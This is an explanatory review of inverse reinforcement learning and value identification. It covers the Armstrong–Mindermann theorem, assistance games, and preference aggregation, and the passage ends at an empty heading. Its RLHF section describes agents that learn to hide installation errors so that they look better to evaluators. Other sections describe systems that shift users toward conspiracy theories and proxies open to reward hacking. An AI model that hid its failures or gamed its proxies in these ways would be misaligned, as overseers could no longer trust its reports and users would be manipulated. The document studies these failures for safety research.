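Occasional mistakes can reveal more about a person's values than perfect choices would. In a common model, people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the power of each option's value. Under this model, someone who orders tea nine times for every coffee values tea about 2.2 units (ln 9) more than coffee. A reward of zero everywhere would predict equal numbers of each, so it no longer fits. Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason not to conclude from the zero reward that rewards can never be identified. But we get this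 extra information only if we know how the person makes mistakes.

### When the observer does not know how people err

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without that knowledge. They describe a person by two things, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The person's policy π is the result:

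p(R) = π

The observer wants to find R but sees only the policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer has complete knowledge of the policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, and of how the environment works, but lacks any assumption about p. Watching for longer cannot help, because the observer can already predict every action.

Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. To prove it, take any policy π and any reward function R, and let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so the observer cannot rule out any reward function.

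This can cause large losses when an assistant has to act. Suppose it must choose between options A and B, each worth something between −1 and 1 to the person. If it always picks A, it may lose as much as 2, the worst possible loss, because A may be worth −1 and B worth 1. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other method guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, which is that whatever the assistant does, it loses at least half of the worst possible amount under some reward function.

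### Why the simplest explanation need not be the true one

The planner in this proof is absurd, since it makes a person's behaviour independent of what they want. Scientists usually rule out absurd explanations that fit the data by preferring simpler ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that this does not work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and show that three absurd explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation can be.

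Suppose Tom sets his alarm every evening for 6 a.m. so he can go running, and every morning he presses snooze and goes back to sleep. A friend would say that Tom wants to be fitter but finds it hard to leave a warm bed. The table gives the three absurd explanations and the scores of Tom's options under each.

| | Fully rational | Fully anti-rational | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening: sets the alarm (what Tom does) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
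| Evening: leaves it off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six o'clock: presses snooze (what Tom does) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Six o'clock: gets up and runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How Tom chooses | Takes the highest score | Takes the lowest score | Follows a fixed list and ignores the scores |

All three explanations predict Tom's behaviour perfectly, but an assistant should act very differently depending on which is true. If Tom is fully rational, it should set the alarm and let him sleep through it. If he is anti-rational, it should leave the alarm off and get him out of bed for a run. If he is indifferent, nothing it does matters to him. If the friend is right, it might suggest putting the alarm across the room.

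The proof that these explanations are simple has three steps:

1. Every explanation that fits contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into any of the three explanations. For the fully rational one, they give a score of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and then pick the highest score.
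3. Each of the three is therefore only slightly longer than the policy, and so only slightly longer than the simplest explanation.

Simplicity also fails to separate the true reward function from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function R as −R, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the reversed pair produces the same behaviour and takes only two more minus signs to describe. In this version of the friend's explanation, Tom wants to be unfit but plans as if he wanted to be fit, and he has the same trouble leaving a warm bed.

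The result depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true explanation can be written as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the highest score take little code.

An explanation can also be "nearly as simple" as another and yet much less likely. Under the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation that is 20 bits shorter than another is about a million times as likely. The proof alone does not rule out that the true explanation is the shortest by such a margin.

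Armstrong and Mindermann argue, as a conjecture, that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones. An explanation that people would accept has to include the exact size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also has to settle what counts as a mistake, but people disagree about this across cultures and sometimes change their own minds. The policy contains none of this information. The argument is convincing at least when applied to people, because their biases are numerous and irregular.

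Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help either, because in each absurd explanation one of the two is trivial. Requiring both to be about equally complex would exclude all three explanations, but it would still allow mixtures, such as one in which Tom is fully rational on some days and indifferent on others.

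### Adding assumptions about people

People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption is that someone who misses an achievable goal did not necessarily want to miss it. They hope that a few of these assumptions would let a system learn the rest from data. This proposal accepts the theorem but leaves open who should choose the assumptions when people disagree.

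de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes inferring values from other values. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having the flu. The same reasoning extends to things that a person has never had a chance to show. Almost everyone would object to a scorpion in their bedroom, because it threatens their health.

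This could greatly reduce how much behaviour a system needs to see. But it assumes that people choose means that serve their ends, and an anti-rational Miriam would get vaccinated because she wanted the flu. It also does not settle which of a person's wishes an assistant should serve. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to only because they falsely believe smoking is nearly harmless.

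Another option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. Perhaps she wants to win money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing, and has judged from his confident manner that his hand is better. Her reward in one case is the exact negative of her reward in the other.

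The two versions of Alice act alike here but do different calculations. One works out her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, while the other works it out from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. An observer who could read the calculation could tell them apart, so this method does avoid the theorem, which assumes the observer sees only the policy. But the observer would have to know what each part of the calculation refers to, and nobody can yet read a human brain in this way.

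### Learning people's biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner as well as the reward. They restated Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, then added assumptions to get around it. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, because someone who always seeks the best result looks the same as someone who always seeks the worst result under the opposite reward. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

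Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people who moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. The 12 kinds of simulated people included rational, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, each with and without random mistakes. A neural network served as the planner. For each method, the researchers measured how much of the maximum true reward a system would earn if it planned perfectly for the reward it had inferred.

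| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that the person is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assume that the person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner and the rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learn both together without that start | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. Without the assumption that people are close to rational, the method inferred rewards that were almost worthless, yet it predicted behaviour best. It correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of a rational person's actions in new grids, compared with 63.6 per cent when it started from that assumption. Accurate predictions of what someone will do are therefore weak evidence that a system has correctly inferred what they want.

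Learning biases also lost some reward, because the neural network planned only approximately. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact planner built on that assumption earned 98.1 per cent of the maximum reward, while the neural planner trained with known rewards earned 86.9 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their detailed results are more mixed, since the exact planner earned only 8.7 per cent when the person was rational but made random mistakes. All of these people were simulated, and real people's biases may vary more from task to task.

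### How economists identify preferences

Economists have studied the same problem, which they call identification. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews their methods alongside those of machine learning. Economists infer preferences to predict behaviour under untried policies. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, so its records give little direct evidence of what would happen under a lower tax. Researchers estimated car owners' preferences and used them to simulate other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could benefit most people, raise more revenue and reduce pollution.

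Observed choices do not contain enough information to identify preferences by themselves. Suppose there are 10 situations with three possible actions in each. The three probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so a policy supplies only 20 independent numbers. But there are 30 rewards to find, as well as the person's beliefs and discount factor. Economists add restrictions until the remaining unknowns can be determined:

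- People's beliefs about the results of their actions are correct, an assumption known as rational expectations.
- The discount factor is known in advance.
- The rewards follow a formula with few unknowns, or the reward for one "anchor action" in each situation is known.

If each of the 10 situations has an anchor action, meaning one whose reward is assumed in advance, only 20 rewards remain unknown, and the 20 numbers determine them. For example, a study of people who read fiction in instalments assumed that giving up on a story has a reward of zero.

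Rawat and Rust warn that the anchor assumption is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can still fit past behaviour perfectly but make false predictions about a new policy. To show how little a perfect fit means, they set the reward for each action to the natural logarithm of its probability. If Tom presses snooze on 90 per cent of mornings, the rewards are −0.11 for snoozing and −2.30 for getting up, and the noisily rational model reproduces the 90 and 10 per cent exactly. This explanation is a version of the fully rational one in the table, in which Tom is rewarded for doing whatever he does.

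Researchers can infer one unknown behind a person's behaviour by assuming or knowing another. In professional tennis, they have reasonably assumed that the server wants to win the game, and used this to infer what servers believe about their chances when they aim in different directions. Shah and colleagues similarly use tasks with known rewards to learn how a person plans.

Economists also accept the theorem. The models that Rawat and Rust review assume that people choose rationally, given their beliefs and some influences that the observer cannot see. Even the results about observing people in different conditions rely on a similar assumption. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can determine their reward function up to a constant, but only if the observer knows that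 the person is noisily rational.

### How accurate do the assumptions have to be?

In some fields, fairly crude assumptions work well. Google used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to learn which routes travellers prefer, and Rawat and Rust report that this improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The assumption that travellers are nearly rational is probably close to the truth here, because most of them know roughly what they want from a route and are reasonably good at getting it.

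Inferring values from behaviour is much less safe when people make systematic mistakes. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and finishes late after several long nights. A system that instead assumed the student had a weakness for immediate pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

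Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models tolerate some kinds of error but not others. A slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong model of how the environment responds to actions, can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But they also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (*Human irrationality*, 2021) in which the error shrank as the model of the person became more accurate.

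Chan and colleagues also give an example in which a person's bias, if known, helps an observer infer their preferences. Two rewards, whose sizes the observer doesn't know, lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so an observer who knows that this person is an optimist learns which reward they prefer.

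### What an agent's tools change

An assistant with access to someone's calendar, purchases and location history sees far more of their behaviour than a closed model does. This improves its predictions, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even to an observer who knows the person's entire policy, so no amount of such data avoids it.

Tools can also let an agent change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. These people may have wanted the products all along, or the advertisements may have overridden their judgement. Their behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is right, and a system that earns more from one explanation has a reason to act on it.

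| Theorem | Situation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell; Skalse and Abate: many rewards explain a rational person's behaviour | The agent uses the inferred reward in the environment where it learned it | Holds, but the ambiguity is harmless if the model of the person is right |
| | The agent uses it in a new environment | Holds, and the agent may choose wrongly |
| Armstrong and Mindermann: any reward fits any policy, given a suitable planner | The agent collects more records of behaviour | Holds |
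| | The designers build in assumptions about how people err | Lapses if the assumptions are strong enough. The limit moves to whether they are true, which behaviour alone cannot show. |
| | The agent can read how the person reaches decisions | Lapses if it also knows what each step refers to |

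## Does asking people, or experimenting, remove the limit on learning values?

An agent can ask people what they want, or give them new choices and see how they react, instead of relying only on old records of their behaviour. Experiments can largely remove one limit on learning values, which is that many reward functions explain the behaviour of a perfectly rational person. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a second limit, that any reward function explains the behaviour of a person whose mistakes follow an unknown pattern. Neither experiments nor questions remove this limit without further assumptions.

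### Experiments on a rational person

Suppose someone always walks to a café and never to a bookshop that is just as close. They may have no interest in the bookshop, or they may like it but prefer the café. If roadworks lengthen the route to the café, where they go then can show which is true. In the table, the café is worth 10 points, each block of walking multiplies a destination's value by 0.9, and the person visits only one of the two.

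| | Café 4 blocks away, bookshop 4 | Café 11 blocks away, bookshop 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bookshop worth 0 | Café (6.6 against 0) | Café (3.1 against 0) |
| Bookshop worth 6 | Café (6.6 against 3.9) | Bookshop (3.9 against 3.1) |

If the person now goes to the bookshop, it must be worth at least 4.8 points to them (10 × 0.9⁷), because the café is seven blocks further away. Other roadworks would narrow the range.

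This example is simplified from *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), which separates two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward or changing the unit never changes what a rational person does. Experimental ambiguity arises because one environment reveals too little, and a second environment can reduce it. The one exception is that no experiment can rule out a reward of zero everywhere.

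An experimenter who can set up any environment needs surprisingly few experiments:

1. The experimenter first finds the best and worst situations. In each pair of situations, the person chooses whether to stay in one or move to the other. One experiment tests all the pairs at once, so it halves the number of candidates.
2. The experimenter then places every other situation between these two. The person chooses between staying in a situation and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. If they are indifferent when the gamble has a 70 per cent chance of the best, the situation is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

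For 1,000 situations and an accuracy of 0.01, this takes about 27 experiments: ten to find the best, ten to find the worst and seven to place all the others.

Nobody can rearrange a real person's world this freely, so Amin and Singh also studied an experimenter who can only put up walls in a maze of 100 squares. A simulated agent valued one square at 10 points, five at 1 point and the rest at 0. With a single maze, even the best method misjudged some square by more than 5 points. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible worked well. A shopping assistant that can vary its offers is in a similar position to this experimenter.

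Amin and Singh assume that people always choose the best action. Cao and colleagues instead assume noisy rationality, and they show why one environment is not enough. Suppose we know the probability π(a|s) that a person takes action a in situation s. We can then choose any numbers v(s) for how good each situation is, counting all future rewards, and exactly one reward function will fit both these numbers and the behaviour:

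f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the situations that may follow)

Here γ is the discount factor, and a larger λ means noisier choices. The person's choices show how good an action is overall, but not how much of that value comes from the immediate reward and how much from what the action leads to.

A second environment or discount factor changes the future part but not the immediate reward. With ten situations and three actions, comparing the two sets of behaviour gives 30 equations for 20 unknown values. These determine the reward up to a constant, unless the two cases are too similar. If they are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the behaviour cause large errors in the reward.

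Patience matters in the example of the commuter who may or may not like arriving at the station. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 9 points for arriving exactly offset the 10 points lost on leaving. A less patient commuter with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.5 counts the later loss as only 5 points, so arriving brings a net gain of 4 and this commuter will sometimes detour through the station. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition under which observing two people who differ only in patience is enough to infer the rewards they share. In practice, the hard part would be knowing that two people want the same things.

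### Questions to a person whose mistakes are unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers asking people questions, though they do not discuss it, because being asked a question is a situation and answering is an action. They assume the observer knows the person's whole policy, so the observer already knows every answer, and every reward function still fits that policy.

Suppose Tom sets his alarm for a 6 a.m. run and then presses snooze. An assistant asks whether he wants to go running, and he says yes. If Tom is fully rational, he says yes because saying yes is rewarding, but running may not be. If he is anti-rational, he says yes because that answer serves him worst. If he is indifferent, he says yes because it is the next item on his fixed list. His answer fits all three explanations, and asking more questions would not rule any of them out.

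In everyday life we would simply believe Tom, which means assuming that his answers reflect his values. What we infer about his values depends almost entirely on that assumption. Some assumption of this kind is surely reasonable, but we can't assume that people always report their values correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people tend not to notice their own biases. An assistant that asks Tom at ten in the evening and again at six in the morning may well get two different answers, and it then needs a further assumption about which one to act on.

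### When more data cannot help, and when it can

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, prove a simpler result about records alone, which they describe as a restricted version of Armstrong and Mindermann's obstacle. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same data with the same probabilities, but the person prefers a different action in each. Any method that uses only these data then has an error rate of at least one half in one of the worlds.

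The reasoning resembles Li and colleagues' argument about two runs that leave the same record. The method recommends each action equally often in both worlds, so its chances of being right in the two worlds add up to at most 1. In at least one world, it is therefore right at most half the time, however much data it gets from the same source.

In Alpay and Alpay's example, someone is deciding whether to join a church, decline or postpone the decision. Every message and reported feeling is the same in both possible worlds, and only an unexpressed preference about commitment differs. Another diary entry about a pleasant dinner with church members therefore cannot show which preference the person has. Alpay and Alpay point out that the right output is "unresolved", which is different from advising the person to postpone.

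The proof stops applying once the agent obtains data that differ between the worlds. These data can come from a reliable statement of what the person wants, or from an experiment in which the person would act differently in each world. A justified assumption that rules out one of the worlds also works. The statement must be reliable because, in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the rival explanations predict the same answer to every question, so a statement separates them only if we have some other reason to trust it.

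More records can even do harm if an agent stores its own interpretations alongside the evidence. Alpay and Alpay tested a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 32 invented cases, with questions such as whether someone had given permission. The model answered each question twice and, with labelled sources, got 45 of 64 answers right. After the researchers added five copies of an assistant's false summary, it got 32 right, which is no better than guessing. When software removed the summaries before the model saw them, the score was again 45, because the model's input was the same as in the first test. A larger model would probably do better, but an agent that rereads its own notes about a user faces the same risk of counting one guess as several pieces of evidence.

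### Assistance games

A person who knows that an agent is learning from them can also teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows the parameter θ that determines it. Both know the robot's initial probability distribution over θ, and each sees what the other does. If the robot learns that the human wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get the human coffee rather than coming to want coffee itself.

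Their main example has two rounds. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. The table compares two things that the human could do.

| The human makes | Value of the human's items | The robot then makes | Value of the robot's items |
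|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

A human working alone would make two staples. With a robot watching, the human does better to make one of each item, which gives up 0.02 points but signals a near-even preference and gains 4.1 points in the next round. In the best joint strategy, the human does this whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumed the human was simply making the most valuable items would misread the signal.

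Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned from a demonstration on a grid. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after ones that collected the most reward. It learned best when it expected moderate noise in the human's choices.

The game avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by making strong assumptions about the human, who must know a fixed θ and act on it in a way the robot can interpret. The best joint strategy also requires the two to coordinate perfectly beforehand, as if someone could program them both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "clearly infeasible in reality", although they suggest it could help train people to be better teachers.

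Even these assumptions are not always enough to identify the reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that an assistance game in a single environment still has the old ambiguity, and suggests combining such games with several tasks. Scale is another problem. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier work used small grids with about ten possible reward parameters or fewer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both players to learn good strategies over many rounds, instead of agreeing on them in advance.

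There may also be no θ to find. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses cases where a person prefers neither of two options but doesn't find them equally good. Someone might be unable to choose between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. If they were exactly indifferent, a slightly cheaper flight to Lisbon would settle the choice. If the cheaper flight doesn't settle it, their preferences are incomplete, and an answer they give when required to rank the two won't reflect a preference they already had.

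### People judge what they can see

A common way to learn from people's answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then favours outputs the reward model scores highly. In the ideal case, where people are noisily rational and see everything the system does, their comparisons determine the total value of every course of action up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best policy.

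Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when people see only part of what an agent does. In their main example, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages, while the person judging it sees only the log. The following numbers are invented to show the effect. An installation works half the time, and a success is worth 5 points. A visible failure is worth −3, and a hidden one −4 because it is harder to repair. Not trying is worth 0. If the log shows nothing about the installation, the person thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90 per cent chance that it never tried.

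| The agent | True average value | Average value as the person sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves errors visible | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hides errors | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Training on this person's feedback teaches the agent to hide errors. The result would reverse if the person thought a silent log was more than 75 per cent likely to hide a failure.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version, for cases where the same events always look the same to the person. Suppose that the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and that the truly best policy does not look best. Then the policy that looks best has at least one of two faults:

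- Deceptive inflation: people overestimate it more than they would the best policy, and it looks better as a result.
- Overjustification: people underestimate it less, but the agent pays for this with worse results. An agent might print long logs that nobody wants to read because its user distrusts silence.

The proof starts from the fact that how good a policy looks equals its true value, plus any overestimate, minus any underestimate. The learned policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so it must have a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate than the best policy does. These are the two faults. Neither definition requires the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

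Knowing exactly what people see and believe helps a system learn their values, but it isn't always enough. In the installation example, a success looks the same to the person whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Feedback therefore gives only an average over the two cases, which is fully consistent with a reward function that greatly favours suppressing errors. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best policy. A learner that knew what the person could see found it in three, but this kind of ambiguity remained in the fourth.

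Tools make the problem worse, because much of an agent's work happens out of view. Lang and colleagues give the example of users who rated ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it had read. Developers could pay for some thorough reviews alongside many quick ones, or let people question the agent about what it did, which works only if its replies are accurate.

### Learning from preferences that the agent can change

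Interaction can also change the values the agent is trying to learn. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first, Bob values being shown one at −100. Once he has seen one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values each further one at +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original view.

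A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will always show him conspiracy theories if it has more than two steps. Over ten steps, it scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

One correction is to judge everything by the preferences Bob had at the start, which protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him one. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned its goals from a patient's first session could encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would later have questioned.

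Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define what a system should aim for when people's preferences change. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. The comparison does not prove that no better definition exists, but there is reason to doubt that data could identify the right one. The same ratings could fit either an undesirable influence or a welcome one, as when someone comes to enjoy a healthy habit they once disliked. Telling the two apart requires knowing which changes people regard as legitimate, and the ratings do not contain that information. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

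### When the people asked disagree

The discussion so far has assumed there is only one person to ask. Suppose instead that three people rank an assistant's possible responses to a medical question: a short answer, a detailed answer or a referral to a doctor.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Short | Detailed | Referral |
| Ben | Detailed | Referral | Short |
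| Chloe | Referral | Short | Detailed |

Ana and Chloe prefer short to detailed, Ana and Ben prefer detailed to a referral, and Ben and Chloe prefer a referral to short. No reward function can agree with all three of these two-to-one majorities, because its scores would have to satisfy short > detailed > referral > short. The agent already knows everyone's ranking perfectly, so asking again does not help.

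Arrow's theorem shows that the problem extends beyond majority voting. It applies to any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. If the rule ranks any option A above another option B whenever everyone does, and its ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, then it must always follow the preferences of one particular person.

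The theorem covers rules that use only rankings. An agent could also ask how strongly people feel, but it would then need a way to compare the strength of Ana's feelings with Ben's. People might also exaggerate. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that learns from several people and then maximises the sum of their rewards. Each person has a reason to mislead the robot, although the incentive is weaker if they must first act on the preference they are pretending to have and accept a worse result for themselves.

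Training a single reward model on many people's comparisons combines their preferences. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives each output a score and assumes people are noisily rational when they compare outputs. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that if the model can give every output its own score, the result matches the Borda count, a voting rule that, with three options, gives 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place.

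Suppose three people rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But if each ranking gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last, A gets 6 points and B gets 7, so the reward model would favour B. This is not obviously a mistake, since nobody ranks B last.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, find a more serious failure. They study reward models that score an output by a weighted sum of fixed features, such as length or politeness, and they test two requirements:

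- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers a to b, the reward model must rank a above b.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to express it, the reward model must produce it.

They prove that the standard method and a wide family of similar methods can violate both. The reward model may thus rank b above a even though everyone prefers a. This can happen because the model cannot score each output separately. Changing the weight on politeness affects every output at once, so the weights that best fit all the comparisons overall may get a unanimous one wrong.

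This is a limit of particular methods. Ge and colleagues construct another rule that meets both requirements. The second requirement does not apply when no ranking agrees with every majority, as with Ana, Ben and Chloe. The proof also assumes fixed features, whereas developers often train the features too. It does not show how often violations occur in practice. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that produces fewer violations than the standard method on both real and synthetic data, and can handle circular majorities.

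### Verdicts

| Theorem | Situation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell; Cao and colleagues: many rewards explain a rational person's behaviour in one environment | The agent can vary the environment enough | Lapses, apart from harmless differences such as an added constant, if the model of the person is right |
| Armstrong and Mindermann: any reward fits any policy, given a suitable planner | The agent asks questions or experiments | Holds, unless the designers also assume how answers relate to values |
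| Alpay and Alpay: data that are the same in two worlds cannot separate them | The agent collects more of the same data | Holds |
| | The agent obtains a reliable statement, or runs an experiment that would turn out differently in the two worlds | Lapses |
| Lang and colleagues: feedback can favour a policy that only looks best | Tools let the agent do work that people do not see | Begins |
| Arrow: no rule for combining rankings meets all the conditions | The agent learns everyone's ranking exactly | Holds |
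| | The agent also learns how strongly people feel | Moves to the problem of comparing strength of feeling between people |
| Ge and colleagues: standard reward learning can overrule a unanimous preference | The agent asks more people | Holds |
| | Developers use a different rule to combine preferences | Lapses for rules that guarantee Pareto optimality |

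## Is any proxy reward safe to optimise once an agent has more ways to act?

However an agent learns what people want, the reward function it learns is usually only approximately right. A proxy reward is a reward function that a system optimises in place of the true reward, which is the one its owner intends. For example, a coding system might optimise the number of passing tests in place of the quality of the code. A proxy is safe to optimise if raising it never lowers the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that almost no proxy is safe in this sense.

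### Hackable and unhackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the average proxy reward but lowers the average true reward, and unhackable otherwise. Some proxies are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. An *equivalent* proxy ranks all policies as the true reward does, and a *trivial* one gives every policy the same score.

Whether any other proxy is unhackable depends on which policies the agent can follow. Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug, update the documentation, do both or do neither. The fix is worth 3 points to the owner and the update is worth 2. The proxy gives 1 point for the fix and none for the update.

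| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do neither | 0 | 0 |
| Update the documentation only | 0 | 2 |
| Fix the bug only | 1 | 3 |
| Do both | 1 | 5 |
| Fix the bug half the time, and never update the documentation | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If the agent can follow only the first four policies, the proxy is unhackable because no switch among these four raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The proxy does give the same reward to some policies that differ in true value. Adding the randomised policy in the last row makes the proxy hackable, because switching to it from "update the documentation only" raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.5.

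Skalse and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot does not randomise, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Leaving things out of a proxy is roughly safe when they are worth no more in total than any single thing included.

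### Why randomised policies leave almost no safe proxies

In their main theorem, Skalse and colleagues consider the set of all randomised policies in any environment with finitely many situations and actions. They prove that if neither the proxy nor the true reward is trivial, the proxy is unhackable on this set only if the two are equivalent.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with the weights set by the reward function. In the example, each policy is a point (x, y) in a square, where x is the probability of fixing the bug and y is the probability of updating the documentation. The true reward is 3x + 2y, so policies with equal true reward lie on a straight line. Policies with equal proxy reward lie on a line in a different direction.

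Both lines drawn through any point inside the square cross there and divide the area around it into four wedges. In one wedge, the proxy is higher than at the starting point and the true reward is lower, so any step into it is a hack. This wedge is absent only if the two lines coincide and both rewards rise in the same direction, which makes them equivalent, or if one of the rewards is constant.

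The wedge reaches up to the starting point, so the argument works in any region of policies without gaps, however small. Skalse and colleagues show that the argument therefore still applies if we consider only policies with near-maximal proxy scores, or only nearly deterministic policies.

A finite set of policies does have gaps, so the wedge may contain none of the policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for such sets, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking. The reward at that point ties the two policies without reversing their order, so it can serve as the proxy.

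*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that the exception fails if the points for all the policies lie on one line, a condition the original statement left out. Suppose the agent has to divide its whole day between the two tasks. The share of time it spends on bugs then describes each policy, and each reward rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant as that share grows. A proxy that is not constant must therefore rank the policies either in the same order as the true reward or in the reverse order.

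The exception for finite sets gives little reassurance about agents built on language models, because these models usually choose their words partly at random and training changes the probabilities gradually.

### How much a hackable proxy can cost

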